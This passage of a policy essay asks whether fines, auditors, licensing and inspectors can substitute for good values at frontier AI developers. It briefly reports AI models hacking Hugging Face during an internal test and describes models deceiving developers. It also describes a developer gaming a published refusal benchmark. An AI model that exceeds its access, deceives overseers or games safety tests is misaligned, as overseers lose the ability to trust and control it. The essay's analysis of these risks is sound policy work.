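The effect doesn't appear everywhere. In surveys about an imaginary day-care centre, people facing a fine say they would be late less often. A real fine also seems to have worked in the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine, where late pick-ups at 32 after-school centres fell from an average of 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. In *La construction d'une sanction*, Deschamps and Pénin (2014) attribute the difference from Haifa to how the town designed the fine. The town consulted parents and justified the fine by the trouble that lateness caused staff. The amount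 rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. There was no comparison group, and the town made all these choices at once, so nobody can tell which of them mattered.

The EU's AI rules are closer to the French scheme, since the maximum fine rises with turnover and the Commission can withdraw a model. American state laws are closer to the Haifa scheme. An Illinois frontier safety law enacted on 6 July 2026 applies to developers with revenue above $500 million. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026). A developer could reasonably conclude that the state will impose nothing worse than these fines.

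Guilt probably affects companies less than it affects parents, but a company's employees can still feel it. A safety researcher who objects that a launch would break the law has a strong position if colleagues consider breaking the law unthinkable, and a much weaker one if the finance department has already budgeted for the fine.

### Who sets the penalties

The second premise relies on officials, who come under pressure themselves. Regulatory capture, which Sacks alleged in Amodei's plan, can happen without bribery. Suppose a rule would cost five developers $100 million each and save 100 million people $10 each. The public would gain $1 billion and the industry would lose $500 million. But each developer has $100 million at stake and can hire lobbyists, while few people will write to an official about $10. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain the regulation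 they want, partly for this kind of reason.

Regulatory capture can produce rules that are too weak, as well as strict rules that keep out newcomers. When signing the Illinois law, Governor JB Pritzker said that many in Washington were "captive to special interests" that profit from having no regulation, the Daily Herald reported. OpenAI has endorsed the nearly identical laws of California, New York and Illinois as the basis for a national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. It may like these laws because developers write their own frameworks under them, or it may prefer one set of rules to a different set in each state.

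Regulators also need expert advice, and many experts have ties to industry. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) cites research by Abdalla and Abdalla that found a large majority of academic computer scientists had at some point worked for big technology companies or received money from them. Such ties make it harder for a regulator to find an independent second opinion, though they don't make anyone's advice wrong.

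Some protections are fairly simple. A regulator can publish its reasons, limit how soon its staff may join the companies they oversaw, and use funding that the industry can't withhold. Illinois may charge large developers fees to cover the cost of administering its law. Having several regulators also helps, because a company that wins over one still has to deal with the others.

Outside pressure still depends on good values, but in officials and auditors as well as, or instead of, developers. This is an improvement if officials earn nothing from a launch and voters can replace the politicians who appoint them.

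### What outsiders can specify and measure

Developers know far more about their models than any regulator does. In 2021, the year before ChatGPT was released, the first draft of the EU's AI Act ran to over 100 pages without mentioning large language models, as Bryan and Teodoridis (2024) point out in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*.

Early rules can also preserve a bad choice. By 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission accepted applications only for "proven reactor concepts". Light-water reactors came to dominate nuclear power, although experts at the time didn't consider them the most promising design for safety or efficiency.

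Regulators can avoid part of this problem by setting outcomes instead of methods, which is the idea behind regulatory markets. But somebody still has to measure the outcomes, and even the developer may be unable to. Hadfield and Clark note that the engineers who build a general-purpose model can't anticipate or test every use of it. The draft federal bill by Obernolte and Trahan would have licensed private verifiers to monitor the most powerful models. An opinion article supporting the bill, the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, explains that a government agency can't run the necessary tests because they don't exist yet.

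A developer can pass a safety test without achieving its purpose. Suppose a regulator publishes 1,000 dangerous requests and requires models to refuse 99% of them. A developer can train its model on the list until it refuses 990, while an attacker who rewords the requests still gets help 40% of the time. Volkswagen similarly programmed its diesel cars to detect emissions tests and fully control emissions only during them. Secret tests that change each time would make this harder, but a developer that cares only about passing would still look for the easiest way to pass. A developer that cares about preventing attacks would try rewording the requests without being required to.

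### Work inside the company

Some of the most serious risks may arise before a company releases a model. Developers use their strongest models internally to write code and do research, often with fewer safeguards. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and internal systems that might start training runs or change the company's own software. A public model attracts complaints, press reports and outside tests, but regulators may never hear of an internal one unless the company tells them or something goes wrong.

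OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in an incident that began in an internal test, and OpenAI reported it to the EU's AI Office, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*. Illinois might not require a developer to report a similar event. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer can also count, but only if it occurs outside tests designed to provoke deception and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

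California and New York require large developers to send regulators summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. They also expect developers to review their safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines "extensively". Kwon and Casper add that regulators receive no underlying test data and have no independent way to verify the summaries. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) proposes more specific reports on what each internal model can do, how staff use it, which safeguards apply and who is responsible. These reports would help, but regulators would still be relying on information from the company.

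### Auditors, whistleblowers and resident inspectors

Auditors with access to a company's records could check what it reports. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of assurance. At the first level, the best that current practice achieves, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At the second, they see more confidential material and examine the whole organisation as well as its models. They could rule out significant deception only at the fourth level, and the top two levels aren't yet technically or organisationally feasible.

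This is a serious problem for the third premise. Today's audits work best on companies that are mostly honest, but the argument is supposed to work even for developers with bad values, who are also the most likely to deceive an auditor.

Illinois will be the first state to require frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in January 2028. The auditor will see unredacted documents, neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. But the developer will still choose and pay the auditor, as factories in Gujarat did under the system that produced so many false reports. A developer that wrote itself a weak safety framework could also pass easily.

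Employees may know things that auditors wouldn't think to ask about. Illinois and California protect some employees who report dangers and require large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, while New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois and California protections cover staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer in another department who discovers a problem may not qualify.

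Whistleblowing also depends on values, because somebody has to care enough to risk their career. Money could provide some of the motive. In large cases, the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects. But 30% of a $1 million fine is $300,000, which may be less than a senior researcher at a leading AI company earns in a year.

American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with access to live monitoring data. Amodei's plan would similarly put evaluators inside AI companies, where they could watch models that the public never sees. This is probably the best available way to address the risks of companies using models internally. But Kwon and Casper argue that no single checkpoint can capture the risk when systems change constantly and can call on or modify one another. Inspectors who spend years beside the same people may also come to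 share their outlook, so they need to move between companies.

### Stopping a catastrophe before it happens

A fine or a lawsuit can't undo a catastrophe, and the threat of either does little to deter a developer that couldn't pay or is sure nothing will go wrong. For the worst risks, outside pressure can therefore work without a change in developers' values only if someone has the power to stop dangerous work beforehand.

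Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, proposed letting the government block deployment of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm. The proposal would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations by companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development, according to Quartz (2026). But by the time a model is ready for release, its developer may have used it internally for months, and someone may already have stolen a copy.

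A regulator could act earlier by requiring a licence before any training run above a certain size. To get one, the developer would have to show that its security and testing plans were adequate. Nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do until it exists, so the regulator would have to judge these plans without knowing exactly how dangerous the model would be. It could reduce this uncertainty by licensing the run in stages, with tests between them.

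Advance approval also requires an agency that can evaluate models as fast as developers release them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework under which a federal agency would evaluate every frontier model before release. The agency couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the agency missed its evaluation deadline. If the agency had the staff to evaluate four models a year and developers released ten, six would reach the public without a completed evaluation.

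Bryan and Teodoridis would reserve advance restrictions for specific, foreseeable and preventable harms and leave the rest to liability, because a regulator might block the experiments that would make the technology safer. This is reasonable when a court can compensate the victims and the industry can learn from the mistake, but much less convincing when the harm is irreversible. Bryan and Teodoridis themselves cite theoretical work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman that supports keeping a technology out of high-risk sectors until its use in safer sectors has shown that serious harm is unlikely.

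### Putting values first

If rules can't reach every important decision, it may be better to make sure that the people at the frontier care about safety. Anthropic has defended its existence with this argument. In a statement that Lawfare quotes, the company calls its work "a calculated bet" that if powerful AI is coming anyway, safety-focused developers should be at the frontier.

The case for also changing developers' values is that staff make many decisions that no law could list, such as whether to investigate an odd test result, whether to put a worry in writing, and whether a model needs another week of work. A careful company gets these decisions right more often, including when nobody is checking.

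One developer's values don't restrain its competitors. In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause alone and gave competition as the reason. A careful developer at the frontier also adds a competitor, which makes a catastrophe more likely in Gan's model. Anthropic's participation makes AI development safer only if its influence on other developers outweighs the competitive pressure it adds.

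Economists disagree about whether competition always discourages good behaviour. Bryan and Teodoridis describe work by Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole that finds two opposing effects: competition increases the number of customers a developer loses by behaving well, but reduces the profit lost on each. Suppose a developer with 1,000 customers refuses to offer a harmful feature. With little competition, it might lose 100 customers worth $100 each in profit, or $10,000. With strong competition, it might lose 500 customers worth $10 each, or $5,000. The refusal costs the developer less in the second case, but five times as many people now use a rival's harmful product. Developers could keep good values in such a market without protecting the public very much.

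### How rules and values can support each other

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite described a way to combine rules with goodwill in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*. A regulator begins with advice and persuasion, on the assumption that the company wants to comply. If that fails, it issues warnings, then fines, and finally takes away the licence. Ayres and Braithwaite drew these steps as a pyramid because most cases should end near the bottom. A company has more reason to accept advice if it knows what follows a refusal, and a regulator that doesn't treat willing companies as suspects is less likely to lose their cooperation.

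Schell-Busey and colleagues noted that their finding about combined measures resembles this approach, and they recommended consistent inspections with a cooperative or educational element. But combined measures aren't necessarily applied in sequence, so the finding doesn't show that regulators should start gently. Braithwaite (2016), in *In Search of Donald Campbell*, called such an assessment "long overdue" but acknowledged that the underlying studies had limits.

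The United States has mild and severe ways to enforce rules on frontier AI, but little in between. The states can require documents and impose fines that a large developer would hardly notice. The federal government went straight to suspending Claude Fable 5. The EU has a fuller range, from informal talks and requests for information to large fines and withdrawal, though it hasn't yet used the most severe measures on a general-purpose model.

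Safety culture means the shared habits inside a company that determine how people handle danger when no one is looking. Sociologists have studied it in air traffic control, nuclear plants and aircraft carriers, which they call high-reliability organisations because they manage very dangerous technology with few serious accidents. Arbel argues that such a culture can come before regulation. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators founded their own institute to promote professional standards before regulators had codified them. Volvo made three-point seat belts standard in 1959, nine years before federal law required seat belts in new cars.

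Neither example shows values working without outside pressure. The nuclear operators already had a powerful regulator, and another accident at any plant could have turned the public against all of them. Volvo's customers were buying protection for themselves, so its success is weak evidence that a company can profit by protecting strangers.

Arbel would use rewards to build safety culture, including tax credits for safety research, preference in government purchasing, and a presidential medal. These rewards would strengthen the position of staff who already argue for safety inside each company. The evidence for such rewards is mixed. Workplaces in a voluntary federal safety programme have injury rates about 50% below their industry's average, but they need a good record to join, so the programme may not be the cause. Arbel acknowledges that it is hard to distinguish real safety research from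 work that just makes a model more capable, so some of the money would probably subsidise what developers were going to do anyway.

The two day-care results suggest why the design of a penalty matters for values. In Haifa the fine may have replaced parents' sense of obligation, while the town of Asnières-sur-Seine used its fine to remind parents of that obligation. An AI law could also remind developers of their obligations by stating whom a duty protects and treating a deliberate breach as misconduct, with consequences that a company cannot avoid by paying.

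### How much evidence to require before regulating

Some opponents of early regulation argue that the evidence isn't good enough yet. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53, and said that the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". The same year, Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued that policymakers should commit themselves heavily only if the evidence of risk meets a high standard. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor went further and argued that estimates of the probability of disaster from human-level AI aren't meaningful, because there are no past data to calibrate them.

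The nuclear example shows why someone might want to delay regulation, since a premature rule can do lasting damage. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* argues that this concern applies only to some rules. A ban on a food ingredient restricts what a company may sell, while a nutrition label requirement makes it disclose information. A lack of evidence may justify postponing restrictions, but it is a reason to adopt disclosure rules, which produce the missing evidence. Companies that aren't required to record dangers have a reason not to, because lawyers warn that an engineer's email about a defect can later lose them a lawsuit.

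An invented example shows how both sides could be right. Suppose a strict rule would cost $3 billion and prevent a $100 billion disaster, and that a 0.1% and a 5% chance of the disaster seem equally likely. The average is 2.55%, so the expected harm is $2.55 billion and the rule isn't worth its cost. But if the government could learn the true chance from companies' reports, it could adopt the rule only when the chance was 5%, saving $5 billion in expected harm at a cost of $3 billion. There is a 50% chance of that $2 billion gain, so the reports are worth up to $1 billion. A government could therefore reject the strict rule for now and still require the reports.

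The example assumes that the reports are accurate and arrive before the disaster. New York City's hiring audits show that neither accuracy nor compliance is guaranteed. For some risks, the first direct evidence is the disaster itself. The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986. A shuttle with a one in ten chance of failure on each launch would still complete nine flights in a row 39% of the time, so Challenger's record was poor evidence of safety.

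*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* also points out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more research to delay regulation for decades. This history is a good reason to check who is asking for more evidence, but it doesn't make the request wrong. It would be more useful if anyone asking for more evidence stated in advance how much would be enough, and of what kind. Some AI risks that people dismissed as hypothetical in 2024 have since happened on a small scale, as in the Hugging Face hack.

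### When the argument holds

Outside pressure can take the place of good values when the harm is visible, somebody can trace it to the company responsible, and the company loses more by causing it than it gains. The people checking must not depend on the company for their income or for all their information. The rule must cover every competitor that could supply the same harmful product. If the harm is irreversible, somebody must have the power to stop the work before the harm occurs and be independent enough to use it.

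Discrimination by hiring software could meet these conditions fairly soon. Researchers can measure it with matched applications, courts can compensate applicants, and a city can bind every employer that recruits there. New York's law has failed to meet them mainly because of choices legislators could reverse.

The internal use of frontier models is far from meeting the conditions under which outside pressure can work without a change in developers' values. Auditors can't yet rule out deception, no American state can block a training run, and a rule in one country doesn't bind developers in another. Meeting the conditions would take higher levels of auditing than exist today, a regulator that can halt work inside a company, and a verifiable agreement among the countries where frontier developers operate. Until then, the safety of internal use will depend partly on whether the people who find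 a problem choose to report it.
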